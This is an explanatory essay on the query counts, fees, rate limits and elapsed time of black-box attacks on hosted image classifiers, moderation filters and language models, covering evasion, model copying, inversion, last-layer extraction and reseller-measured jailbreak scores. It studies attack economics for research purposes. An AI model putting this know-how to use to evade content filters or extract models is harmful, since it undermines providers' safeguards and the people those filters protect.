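# The economics of query budgets in black-box attacks on machine-learning services

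## Why attacks on hosted models need so many queries

In a black-box attack on a machine-learning model, the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs, not its parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it computes. Most outsiders who attack a commercial model are in this position because the provider hosts the model on its own servers. Customers reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send an input and receive an answer. An input and its answer make up one query. The attacker learns about the model by making queries, and the query budget is the maximum number the attacker can make in one attack, or the limit a researcher assumes. Published budgets range from a few hundred queries to several million. Each query can cost money, take time, raise an alarm or use up an account, so the number of queries affects whether an attack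 that works in a laboratory would be worth carrying out in practice.

Most of the research concerns image classifiers, models that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The attacker wants an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. An image is stored as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and the researcher sets a limit, ε, on how far the changed list may be from the original. Under an ℓ∞ limit, no value may change by more than ε, and under an ℓ2 limit, the straight-line distance between the two lists may not exceed ε. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, set an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which lets each colour value change by up to about 13 of the usual 255 steps. They also required a targeted attack, in which the model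 must output one particular wrong class. This is harder than an untargeted attack, where any wrong class will do.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who has the model's parameters can use backpropagation to compute the gradient, which gives how fast the model's output changes as each value in the image rises. The attacker shifts the whole image a little in the most damaging direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) reports that one such method, DeepFool, needed about 7 ordinary runs of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and about 37 backward runs, which compute the gradient. A hosted model doesn't allow backward runs, so an outside attacker has to reconstruct the same information from the model's answers to queries.

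The difficulty of attacking a hosted model depends on what the model returns. A score-based attack uses the confidence scores returned with the classes, while a decision-based attack uses only the label. In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the label-only case as the realistic one because, they say, commercial APIs typically return nothing else. That claim is too broad for the services researchers have attacked. In 2018, Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only its top classes, and Google Photos returned labels without scores.

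With scores, the obvious method is to nudge one value, see how much the score moves, and go on to the next. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so this takes one query for the unchanged image and 150,528 more, all for a single gradient. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used a more accurate version that nudges each value $x_i$ both up and down by a small amount $h$:

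$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $f$ is a quantity that the attacker computes from the returned scores, and $e_i$ picks out the $i$-th value. At two queries per value, estimating one gradient takes 536,406 queries for the 299 by 299 images that the target model accepted. Each step of the attack needs a new gradient, and attacks often take hundreds of steps. Even 100 steps on 224 by 224 images would use some 15 million queries with the one-sided method, which needs about half as many queries per gradient.

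Chen and colleagues therefore never computed a full gradient. They updated 128 values at a time and searched for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, which they stretched over the whole image. This reduced the number of values to search from 268,203 to 3,072. The untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images with a limit of 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries at two per value. They also tried one deliberately hard targeted case, getting the model to classify a photograph of a bagel as a grand piano. This first succeeded in round 15,227, after roughly 3.9 million queries.

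Random directions are much cheaper. Instead of nudging one value, the attacker adds faint random noise to the entire image and records the score, then does the same with other noise patterns. Patterns that raise the score of the wanted class get a large weight in the average, patterns that lower it get a small one, and the weighted average points, on the whole, along the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues wrote the estimate as

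$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{\sigma n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i \, F(x + \sigma \delta_i)$$

where the $\delta_i$ are the noise patterns, $\sigma$ is their strength and $F$ is the score. They used $n = 50$, with the patterns in opposite pairs to reduce the error.

Fifty samples in a space of 268,203 dimensions give a very noisy estimate of the gradient. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is around 0.01, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The estimate is still good enough because the errors of successive steps point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, while the small correct part adds up. The median targeted attack took 11,550 queries, or 231 steps of 50. The same number of steps with pixel-by-pixel gradients would have taken about 124 million queries, although more accurate gradients would presumably have needed fewer steps.

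Ilyas and colleagues also gave this problem its usual name, the *query-limited setting*. The attacker must produce the targeted misclassification within $L$ queries, which allows $L/N$ steps if each gradient estimate takes $N$ queries. They noted that the query limit may reflect other constraints, such as time if the model is slow to answer, or money if each query carries a charge. In their experiments, they set a high cap, a million queries in the query-limited case, and reported how many queries each attack used.

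### When the model returns only a label

The same experiments show how much the scores are worth. Ilyas and colleagues attacked one classifier under three conditions, with the same ε throughout, on 1,000 images (100 for the label-only condition):

| What each answer contains | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
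| The top class only | 90% | 2,700,000 |

Taking away the last score multiplied the median number of queries by more than fifty. Part of that increase comes from the method Ilyas and colleagues used. To replace the missing score, they added random noise to the image 50 times and counted how often the target label remained. Each gradient estimate needs 50 scores, so a single step took 2,500 queries.

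Other decision-based attacks use the boundary between classes, the surface in image space where the label changes. Typically the attacker starts from an image that the model already puts in the wrong class, however little it resembles the original, and moves it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, broke these attacks down into two operations. The first measures the distance to the boundary in a given direction, usually by binary search. The attacker queries the midpoint between a correctly labelled image and a misclassified one, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary to about a thousandth of the starting distance. The second operation uses a single query to test whether a chosen point is on the far side of the boundary.

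An attacker who has found a point on the decision boundary still doesn't know which direction to move next. To estimate it, many attacks query random points around the known one. Each answer gives one bit, which shows the side of the boundary the point is on. The attacker averages the displacements to these points, with a plus sign for one side and a minus sign for the other, to approximate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attacker then moves in that direction, finds the boundary again by binary search, and repeats the process. Khine and colleagues attribute the need for thousands of trial queries to the attacker not knowing the distance or direction to the boundary.

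Targeted attacks are also harder to start, because the attacker must first find a direction that leads to the chosen class. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how rare such directions are among those that move every value by an equal amount, up or down. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a direction derived from an unrelated picture reached the target class 0.5% of the time, compared with 10% for one derived from a picture of the target class. On the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, which has only ten classes, the figures were 21% and 39%.

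### How the counts fell

Researchers counted queries well before anyone attacked deep networks this way. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, proved that an attacker can disguise a message from a linear spam filter, with close to the smallest possible change, using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features (growing no faster than some fixed power of it). Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the result to any classifier in which one of the two classes fills a convex region (one without dents or holes), provided that the attacker measures change by adding up the absolute differences. For straight-line distance, the count can grow exponentially. Even a polynomial count can be very large. For one case in *Classifier Evasion*, the best method known to Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues needs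 a number of queries that grows with the fifth power of the number of input values, which is about 7.7 × 10²⁵ queries for a 224 by 224 colour image. Counts also varied widely in Lowd and Meek's own trials, although one theorem covers them all, from a median of 9,000 queries on the easiest combination of filter and word list to about 6.5 million in the worst single run.

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues was the first decision-based attack to work on large image classifiers. It is a random walk in which the attacker repeatedly proposes a small random move along the boundary and a smaller one towards the original image, and keeps the result only if the label stays wrong. The method adjusts its step size so that about half of the moves along the boundary succeed, so a large share of the queries yield no progress. The steps also shrink as the image nears the original. The attack averaged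 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50 when run until it could improve no further, though Brendel and colleagues noted that far fewer suffice for a change that people would not notice. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and later methods cut that by one to three orders of magnitude.

Part of the reduction in queries came from replacing measurements with single tests. An attack named Opt ran a binary search for every direction it considered. For most directions, its successor, Sign-Opt, uses one query to check only whether the direction is better or worse than the current one. Debenedetti and colleagues ran both until the median image was within an ℓ2 distance of 10 from its original (spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, a change of about 2.6% of the range in each value). Opt took a median of 9,731 queries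 and Sign-Opt 2,873. HopSkipJump, which estimates the boundary's direction from scattered points, took 1,752. Under a strict ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, HopSkipJump took 3,591 queries and RayS took 328. RayS tries only directions in which every value changes by the same amount, and it reverses the sign of the change for whole blocks of the image at a time.

The Boundary Attack needed 4,555 queries to reach an ℓ2 distance of 10. HopSkipJump reduced that number by a factor of 2.6, far less than three orders of magnitude. How much query counts have fallen depends heavily on how small a change the attacker requires, and the Boundary Attack was least efficient when the change was already small.

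Those counts are for untargeted attacks. For targeted, label-only attacks, researchers now set budgets in the thousands and report the success rate at budget B, the share of attempted targets on which an attack succeeds within B queries. In September 2026 Yuan and colleagues reported 40.2% on ImageNet at 5,000 queries, compared with 35.5% for HopSkipJump. They allowed each value to move by a fifth of its range, four times what Ilyas and colleagues had allowed. Using more example pictures of the target class raised the rate, to 77.4% with 30 pictures. Against CIFAR-10 models trained to resist adversarial examples, the same method succeeded 5.7% of the time. A few hundred queries may now be enough for an easy untargeted attack on an undefended classifier, but most harder attacks still don't succeed within several thousand.

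### What large budgets buy, and what they cost

Attackers use large query budgets for three purposes. In evasion, they search for adversarial examples. In model copying, they collect many of the model's answers and train a new model to reproduce them. In model inversion, they use the answers to infer information about the model's training data.

An attacker can also use a copy of the target model for evasion. The copy becomes a surrogate model that the attacker runs locally, and adversarial examples that fool it sometimes fool the original too. If they always did, the attacker could do most of the work without querying the target. But when Chen and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the best targeted attack through a surrogate succeeded 11.5% of the time, against 96.8% for direct queries. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attempt on the commercial service Clarifai in which 18% of targeted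 examples carried over.

So the attacker generally has to query the target, which imposes four burdens. Many providers charge by the query. Queries also take time, and a rate limit, which caps how many queries one account may send in a given period, can make an attack take much longer. Thousands of nearly identical images are also easy to notice. Some queries attract more attention than others, but *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) observed that most decision-based attacks count all queries equally. Finally, a provider can suspend accounts, which the attacker must then replace. *Classifier Evasion*, an earlier theoretical paper by Nelson and colleagues, anticipated much of this. It treated queries as a burden separate from the damage done to the attacker's message, because large numbers of them consume resources and arouse suspicion, and it noted that spammers were already spreading their probes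 over several webmail accounts.

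## What a query costs in money

Providers of image-recognition and moderation services usually charge a fixed fee per image. Providers of language models charge by the length of the input and output text, so an attacker can't know the exact price of a query before the answer arrives. Most queries cost less than a cent or two either way. An attack gets expensive when it needs hundreds of thousands of queries, or when the attacker has to repeat it for thousands of images.

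### Pricing schemes and list prices

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a typical per-image pricing scheme for Rekognition, its image-analysis service. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, the first million images in a month cost $0.001 each, the next four million $0.0008 each and the next 30 million $0.0006 each. Beyond that, labelling an image or checking it for inappropriate content costs $0.00025. The count restarts every month, so an attacker who spreads the queries over several months loses the volume discount.

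Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* counts each feature applied to an image as one billable unit, so a customer who requests both label and face detection for one image pays twice. Most features cost $1.50 per 1,000 units up to five million units a month, but locating objects costs $2.25 and searching the web for similar images costs $3.50. Explicit-content detection is free if the customer also buys label detection for the same image.

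Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety screens images and text for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Turbo360's *AI Content Safety*, a guide to Azure costs, lists fees of $0.75 per 1,000 images and $0.38 per 1,000 text records. A record holds up to 1,000 characters, so a 7,500-character message counts as eight records. Images cost the same regardless of size.

Language models use a finer unit, the token, which is a word or part of a word. Input and output tokens have separate prices, and output usually costs several times as much. With $\alpha$ for the price of an input token and $\beta$ for the price of an output token, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, write the cost of one query as $\alpha L_{\text{in}} + \beta L_{\text{out}}$, where the two $L$s are the lengths in tokens. An attack of $Q$ queries then costs

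$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{Q} \left( \alpha L_{\text{in},i} + \beta L_{\text{out},i} \right)$$

In late 2025, OpenAI's list price for GPT-5 was $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). A query with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens therefore cost $0.00625, four fifths of it for the output. The same query with a ten-token answer would have cost $0.00135, but only if the model didn't reason at length first, because OpenAI bills hidden reasoning as output.

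Conversations cost more than the same number of separate queries, because each new turn normally resends everything that came before. If every turn adds $\ell$ tokens, then $T$ turns send $\ell T(T+1)/2$ input tokens in total. Twenty turns of 500 tokens come to 105,000, compared with 10,000 for twenty separate queries. (Providers often charge much less for the repeated part, which they can store.)

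The answers also vary a lot in length. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 problems from a mathematics competition, the number of tokens per query had a standard deviation of 4,065. If nearly all of that variation was in the output, one standard deviation costs about four cents, several times the cost of the whole query in the example above.

The table gives list prices for single-feature queries, before any free allowance. Amazon's price is from July 2026, Google's from September 2025, and GPT-5's from late 2025. Oracle's comes from an example it was giving customers in March 2025. The last row represents a cheaper model and uses the prices in Wang and colleagues' worked example, $0.50 and $1.50 per million tokens.

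| Service | 1,000 queries | 100,000 queries | 1 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision, labels | $1.50 | $150 | $1,500 |
| Amazon Rekognition, labels or moderation | $1.00 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Azure AI Content Safety, images | $0.75 | $75 | $750 |
| Azure AI Content Safety, text up to 1,000 characters | $0.38 | $38 | $380 |
| Oracle Vision, image classification | $0.25 | $25 | $250 |
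| GPT-5, 1,000 tokens in and 500 out | $6.25 | $625 | $6,250 |
| Cheaper language model, same lengths | $1.25 | $125 | $1,250 |

### What published attacks would cost

Multiplying the query counts in published experiments by these fees gives a rough price per adversarial example. Those experiments attacked laboratory classifiers, and attacking a commercial service might take more or fewer queries. The first two rows below are median counts from Debenedetti and colleagues for untargeted attacks under a strict limit on how much the input could change. The other rows are median counts from Ilyas and colleagues (2018) for targeted attacks.

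| Attack | Queries | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, label only (RayS) | 328 | $0.49 | $0.33 | $0.25 |
| Untargeted, label only (HopSkipJump) | 3,591 | $5.39 | $3.59 | $2.69 |
| Targeted, all scores | 11,550 | $17.33 | $11.55 | $8.66 |
| Targeted, top class and its score | 49,624 | $74.44 | $49.62 | $37.22 |
| Targeted, label only | 2,700,000 | $4,050 | $2,360 | $2,025 |

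Only the targeted, label-only attack costs more than $100 per image. Yuan and colleagues' newer method for that setting uses far fewer queries but changes the image more. Failed attempts also cost money. The method succeeds 40.2% of the time on ImageNet, so if every attempt used its whole budget of 5,000 queries, one success would take on average 5,000 / 0.402, or about 12,400 queries, which cost $19 at Google's price.

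Fees this low don't deter an attacker who needs a single image. They matter more to one who needs many, because each image requires its own search. Ten thousand images at 11,550 queries each take 115.5 million queries. Sending them all within a month would cost about $118,000 with Google's label detection and about $42,000 with Amazon's. The difference is mostly due to volume discounts, which lower Amazon's price from $11.55 to $4.23 an image.

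Ilyas and colleagues did a similar calculation for Clarifai, a company that sold a classifier for images unsuitable for viewing at work. In 2018 Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so they put the cost of a million-query attack at $2,400. The million was a round number chosen for illustration. Their own median attack with full scores took 11,550 queries, which would have cost about $22 at Clarifai's price. The label-only version took 2.7 million queries, which would have cost about $6,500.

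### Free allowances

Small attacks may cost nothing. Google gives each customer 1,000 free units a month for most features. Microsoft has a free tier with 5,000 images and 5,000 text records a month. AWS allows 1,000 free images a month in each of its two main groups of functions during an account's first year. Since July 2025, it has also offered new customers up to $200 in credits. At $0.001 an image, $200 pays for 200,000 queries, enough for 17 targeted attacks of 11,550 queries each.

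In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) used only free quotas to attack filters for violence, pornography and pictures of politicians at Baidu, Google, Alibaba, AWS and Microsoft. One of their methods, an adaptation of the Boundary Attack that changes only the main subject of the picture, succeeded between 36% and 91% of the time, depending on the service. It needed at most a few thousand queries per image. Ordinary image processing, such as adding noise, fooled the filters almost every time.

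Li, Ji and colleagues concluded that anyone could carry out such attacks at very low cost. Even without free quotas, 5,000 queries would have cost under $8 at the most expensive of the five services. Their conclusion seems right for the attacks they tested, but they set themselves an easier task than most researchers do. They counted any wrong label as a success and allowed plainly visible changes as long as people could still recognise the picture. That standard makes sense for getting a forbidden image past a filter, since the intended viewers won't mind some noise. However, the results are weak evidence of what an attack would cost if it had to go unnoticed by people.

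Free allowances also limit an attack's speed. Microsoft throttles customers who reach the free tier's cap, according to its *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. To make 11,550 queries without paying, an attacker with one account would need three calendar months of Microsoft's allowance or twelve of Google's. Allowances can also shrink. Before November 2021, AWS gave new customers 5,000 free images a month, five times the current allowance for one group of functions.

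### Reported costs of inversion and model copying

Model inversion has needed more queries than most evasion attacks. The attacker usually targets a face-recognition model and tries to produce a likeness of a person whose photographs were in the training set. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, put the price of a commercial face-recognition query at $0.001 or more, so an attack that needs 100,000 queries for one person costs at least $100.

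The cost per person depends on how many people the attacker is after. Of the methods they compare, RLBMI starts afresh each time and uses 80,000 queries per person. Mirror first spends 100,000 queries on a set of artificial faces, which it can reuse, and then 20,000 on each person. Their own method, SMILE, uses 2,500 queries at the start and 1,000 for each person, because it does much of the search on a local copy. At $0.001 per query, the bills would be:

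| Method | 1 person | 10 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBMI | $80 | $800 | $4,000 |
| Mirror | $120 | $300 | $1,100 |
| SMILE | $3.50 | $12.50 | $52.50 |

RLBMI costs less than Mirror for an attack on one person, but more for two or more people. Most papers report the query count for a single target, which would wrongly make RLBMI look cheaper for an attacker with a list of names. These costs are also hypothetical, because the main experiments targeted openly available models that the researchers could run themselves. Nobody paid a provider, and no commercial service had the chance to intervene.

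Model copying started out much cheaper, because the first targets were simple. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied two models hosted by Amazon with 650 and 1,485 queries. At Amazon's fee of $0.10 per 1,000 predictions, the larger one cost about 15 cents. Both were logistic regressions, which compute a weighted sum of the inputs and turn it into a probability $p$. In the simplest case, with two classes, each answer gives the attacker one equation,

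$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

in which only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are unknown. A model with $d$ inputs has $d + 1$ unknowns, so $d + 1$ well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all of them. Li, Ji and colleagues object that this can't work on a commercial model with hundreds of millions of parameters, and that Tramèr and colleagues had trained the target models themselves.

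In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. That layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary. Ada's has 1,024 numbers, so the model's scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways, however many prompts the attacker tries. With the scores from enough prompts, the attacker can work out the list's length and then recover the layer, apart from an unknown mixing of the internal numbers.

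Finding the length for ada took fewer than two million queries, which cost only about $1 because the model was cheap and the queries were very short. Two million GPT-5 queries at the query lengths used above would cost $12,500. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the last layer of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. In every case the attacker gets one layer, which can't produce text without the rest of the model.

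An attacker who wants the model's abilities can instead collect its answers and train another model on them, as attackers did in the large distillation campaigns of 2026. The cost depends mainly on how much text the attacker collects. A million exchanges, each with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, would have cost $6,250 at GPT-5's price, not counting the cost of training the copy.

### Whether falling AI prices make attacks cheaper

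In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, a common measure of AI's price, has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost around 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

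Epoch AI's figure describes a buyer who can switch to whichever model reaches the score most cheaply. An attacker usually can't switch, so the cost of black-box attacks may not be falling at the same rate. Someone who wants to get a picture past a particular website's filter has to query that filter, or a service that behaves like it, and a cheaper model elsewhere doesn't change what the filter's provider charges.

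The image services' fees have hardly changed. Li, Ji and colleagues listed Google at $1.50 per 1,000 queries and AWS at $1 in 2019, and both still charge that for the first million queries in a month. AWS did announce a price cut in between (*Amazon Rekognition reduces pricing of all Image APIs by up to 38%*, AWS, 2021), but it left the price at $0.001 per image for the first million and $0.0008 for the next four million, so an attack with a million queries still costs $1,000. The savings go to much larger customers. A customer who labels 100 million images in a month now pays $38,450, 38% less than the $62,200 charged on the old scale.

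Microsoft's filter has become cheaper since its launch. *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023) listed launch prices of $1.50 per 1,000 images and $0.75 per 1,000 text records, about twice what Turbo360 lists now. Halving the fee saves an attacker as much as halving the number of queries, but it is a small change next to a 13-fold fall every year, and research on query-efficient attacks has cut query counts by more than half.

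Language models are a less clear case, since their providers often release new versions at new prices. If a company replaces the model behind its product with a cheaper one, an attacker who queries that product may benefit too. But an attacker who wants to copy the strongest model must pay that model's price, even if last year's model has become cheaper. Falling prices help most with work the attacker can do on any model, such as writing candidate inputs or judging the answers.

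### Paying less than the list price

In a January 2026 pricing document for British public bodies, Google Cloud (2026) set its public prices for Cloud Vision as the maximum they will be charged. The standard discount under that agreement is zero, but buyers who meet certain conditions get additional discounts. Large companies also commonly negotiate their own rates. An outsider with a new account probably gets only the free allowances and automatic volume tiers, so the list price is a reasonable estimate for a small attack.

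The largest discounts come from a grey market in access to American language models. Some American companies, Anthropic among them, don't sell to customers in China, and resellers there offer access through accounts registered abroad. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) found that the usual price was one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens and put the discount at 70–90%. In October 2026, a Korean column, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓* ("China's token grey market"; 안, 2026), put the price at 10% of the official one. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) reported that the trade was still going on in late November. At 10% of the list price, the million GPT-5 queries in the first table would cost $625 instead of $6,250.

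A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per query. Qian reports that some resellers use more tokens than the official service would, possibly on purpose. Some unofficial sellers also charge more than the official price. Zhang and colleagues found one that charged more than seven times as much for a Google model and another that charged 9% more for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

Buyers also can't be sure which model is answering. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three resellers, using a fingerprinting tool that sends selected queries and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 tests, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised, and in three more they matched the advertised model poorly. Two of the resellers advertised GPT-5, but the answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open Chinese model. In a trial where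 the researchers knew the true model, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Error rates that low can't explain 11 mismatches in 24 tests. But the audit covered only three resellers and no Claude models, so its results don't establish how common substitution is in the market Qian describes.

Across the 24 combinations, Zhang and colleagues found no significant relation between price and loss of accuracy, and took this to refute the idea that expensive resellers are more faithful. The evidence is weaker than that, because an analysis with 24 data points and a model that explained only 15% of the variation could easily have missed a moderate relation.

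Getting the wrong model can harm an attack by more than the added cost per query. Suppose that a reseller charges 10% of the list price and that the chance of getting the advertised model is 13 in 24, as in the audit. A query to the right model then costs an average of about 18% of the list price, which is still cheap. But most black-box attacks choose each query based on earlier answers, so answers from another model can send the whole search in the wrong direction.

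Zhang and colleagues tried several known jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model answer requests it should refuse, on official services and through resellers, and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. On one test set, the most effective jailbreak scored 0.90 against Google's official Gemini-2.5-flash and about 0.67 through the resellers, even though the fingerprints matched the advertised model. For GPT-5-mini, another jailbreak scored higher through one reseller than through the official service, though both scores were very low (0.04 and 0.02). An attacker who develops a method through a reseller may therefore have to pay for more queries at the official price to find out whether it works on the official service.

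## Rate limits and the time an attack takes

An attack that costs little money can still take weeks, because providers cap how fast a customer may send queries. Servers reject queries over the limit, and the customer must retry later. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Distributed Black-box Attack*, pointed out that researchers had focused on success rates and query counts, although time is also crucial in attacks on cloud services.

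### Current limits

Providers set limits per second, per minute or per day, and often combine them. OpenAI's page for omni-moderation, a free classifier that screens text and images for harmful content, lists a limit of 250 requests a minute for free users. That rate would allow 360,000 requests a day, but free users also have a daily limit of 5,000, which they can reach in 20 minutes if they send short texts.

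A limit's effect also depends on what it applies to. One customer can hold many API keys, the secret strings that identify its software with every query, but none of the providers in the table sets its limits per key. AWS sets them per account, separately for each operation and geographical region (*Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas*). Google Cloud sets them per project, a workspace within a customer's account. Microsoft sets them per resource, one installation of the service, and also caps all of a customer's resources in a region at a combined 200 queries a second (*Azure Face service quotas and limits*). OpenAI limits both the organisation and each of its projects, and Anthropic limits the organisation.

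At a limit of $r$ queries per second, $Q$ queries take at least $Q/r$ seconds. The table gives this minimum time for a million queries at each service's default limit. The limits are from May 2026 (Azure Face and OpenAI), August (Google), November (AWS) and December (Anthropic).

| Service | Default limit | Time for 1 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Face, free tier | 20 a minute | 35 days |
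| Azure Face, paid tiers | 10 a second | 28 hours |
| Google Cloud Vision, labels | 1,800 a minute | 9 hours |
| Amazon Rekognition, labels or moderation | 5 or 50 a second, depending on region | 56 or 5.6 hours |
| Amazon Rekognition, face detection | 25 or 100 a second, depending on region | 11 or 2.8 hours |
| OpenAI moderation, free tier | 250 a minute, 5,000 a day | 200 days |
| OpenAI moderation, top tier | 5,000 a minute | 3.3 hours |
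| Claude Opus 5.5, lowest to highest standard tier | 4,000 to 13,000 a minute | 4.2 to 1.3 hours |

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figures for Azure Face, and 25 to 100 requests a second for Rekognition's image functions. That range is right for detecting and comparing faces. But labelling and moderation, the functions closest to the classifiers in most attack research, are in the slower group, according to *AWS Amazon Rekognition Service Limits*, a third-party list from AWS Fundamentals.

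Most of the published attacks on single images would fit easily within the paid limits. At 10 queries a second, the untargeted attack that uses 328 queries takes 33 seconds, and the targeted attack that uses 11,550 takes 19 minutes. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues uses 2.7 million queries and is the only one that takes more than three days.

Language-model providers also limit tokens and spending, and these limits can be much tighter than those on requests. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Opus 5.5 but only 400,000 output tokens. At 500 output tokens per query, an attacker could make 800 queries a minute, so a million would take 21 hours. The same tier has a spending cap of $500 a month. If each query cost $0.00625, as in the earlier GPT-5 example, the attacker would reach the cap after 80,000 queries,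 or 100 minutes, and would not finish a million queries until the thirteenth month.

### Rounds and response delay

The figures above assume that the attacker can keep sending queries at the maximum rate. Often that isn't possible, because the next query depends on the last answer. Call a group of queries a round if the attacker can choose all of them before seeing any of the answers. The number of rounds is the attack's sequential depth. With $R$ rounds and a delay of $d$ seconds before each answer, the elapsed time is

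$$T \ge \max\left(\frac{Q}{r},\; R\,d\right)$$

In the score-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues, the 50 queries for each gradient estimate can go out together because the noise patterns are random, so 11,550 queries make 231 rounds. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, took a different approach. Their method picks one random direction, adds it to the image or subtracts it, and uses the score to decide whether to keep the change before it tries another direction. An attack of this kind with 11,550 queries would have about 11,550 rounds. (Their method usually needs fewer queries, but equal counts make the comparison easier.)

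The next table is based on a delay of 70 milliseconds, the figure that *GAMIN* (2019), a paper on model inversion, uses in its time estimate. The table also includes two label-only attacks, the one by Ilyas and colleagues and the Boundary Attack. In both, each step starts from the result of the previous one.

| Attack | Queries | Rounds | No rate limit | 50 a second | 10 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
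| Scores, 50 queries at a time | 11,550 | 231 | 16 seconds | 3.9 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Scores, one query at a time | 11,550 | 11,550 | 13 minutes | 13 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Label only, 2,500 at a time | 2,700,000 | 1,080 | 76 seconds | 15 hours | 75 hours |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 | 23 hours | 23 hours | 33 hours |

Without a rate limit, one of the two score-based attacks takes 50 times as long as the other, even though both use the same number of queries. At a limit of 10 queries a second they take the same time, because even an attacker who waits 70 milliseconds for each answer can send 14 queries a second, which is more than the limit allows. The Boundary Attack uses less than half as many queries as the other label-only attack, but it is slower at a limit of 50 queries a second and faster at 10. A query count is therefore a poor guide to elapsed time unless the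 paper also reports the number of rounds.

*GAMIN* estimates that an average attack takes 320,000 queries and six hours, which matches sending the queries one at a time at 70 milliseconds each. But the method uses queries in groups of 128, so an attacker who sent each group all at once would need 2,500 rounds and have to wait at least three minutes or so in total. The paper notes that batching would speed up the attack but doesn't calculate by how much. A limit of 10 queries a second would raise the time to about nine hours.

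An attacker can sometimes finish sooner by making more queries. A binary search for the decision boundary that uses ten queries takes ten rounds, because each query depends on the previous answer. Testing 31 evenly spaced points at once narrows the boundary's location to one of 32 intervals, and repeating this within that interval narrows it to one of 1,024. This reaches the same precision as the binary search in two rounds but takes 62 queries. The methods that use the fewest queries may therefore be the wrong choice for an attacker with little time.

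Model copying needs only one round of queries, because the attacker can write them all in advance. It would therefore suit the slow, high-volume services that providers sell for work that isn't urgent. OpenAI, for example, accepts background requests with a completion window of two or eight hours. That delay is trivial for a copying attack, but an evasion attack with 231 rounds would take 19 days if every round used the full two hours.

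### Attacks designed for strict limits

In *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018) studied what an attacker could do within a rate limit. They attacked an online DatumBox classifier that labels text as subjective or objective and allowed free users 1,000 calls a day. They collected its labels for tweets and trained a surrogate model to reproduce them. With 5,000 training labels, or five days' worth of free calls, the surrogate disagreed with DatumBox on 12.88% of the tweets in the class where it did worse.

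To reduce the number of labels needed, they used active learning, in which the surrogate helps choose the next queries. They trained a first version on 100 labelled tweets, used it to score new ones, and sent DatumBox only those close to its boundary between the classes. Tweets that the surrogate already classifies with confidence would probably do little to improve it. After 1,007 such queries, disagreement in the worse class had fallen from 33.78% to 19.23%, compared with 31.08% for the same number of randomly chosen tweets. Including 100 labels for testing, the attack used 1,207 queries, so it took two days.

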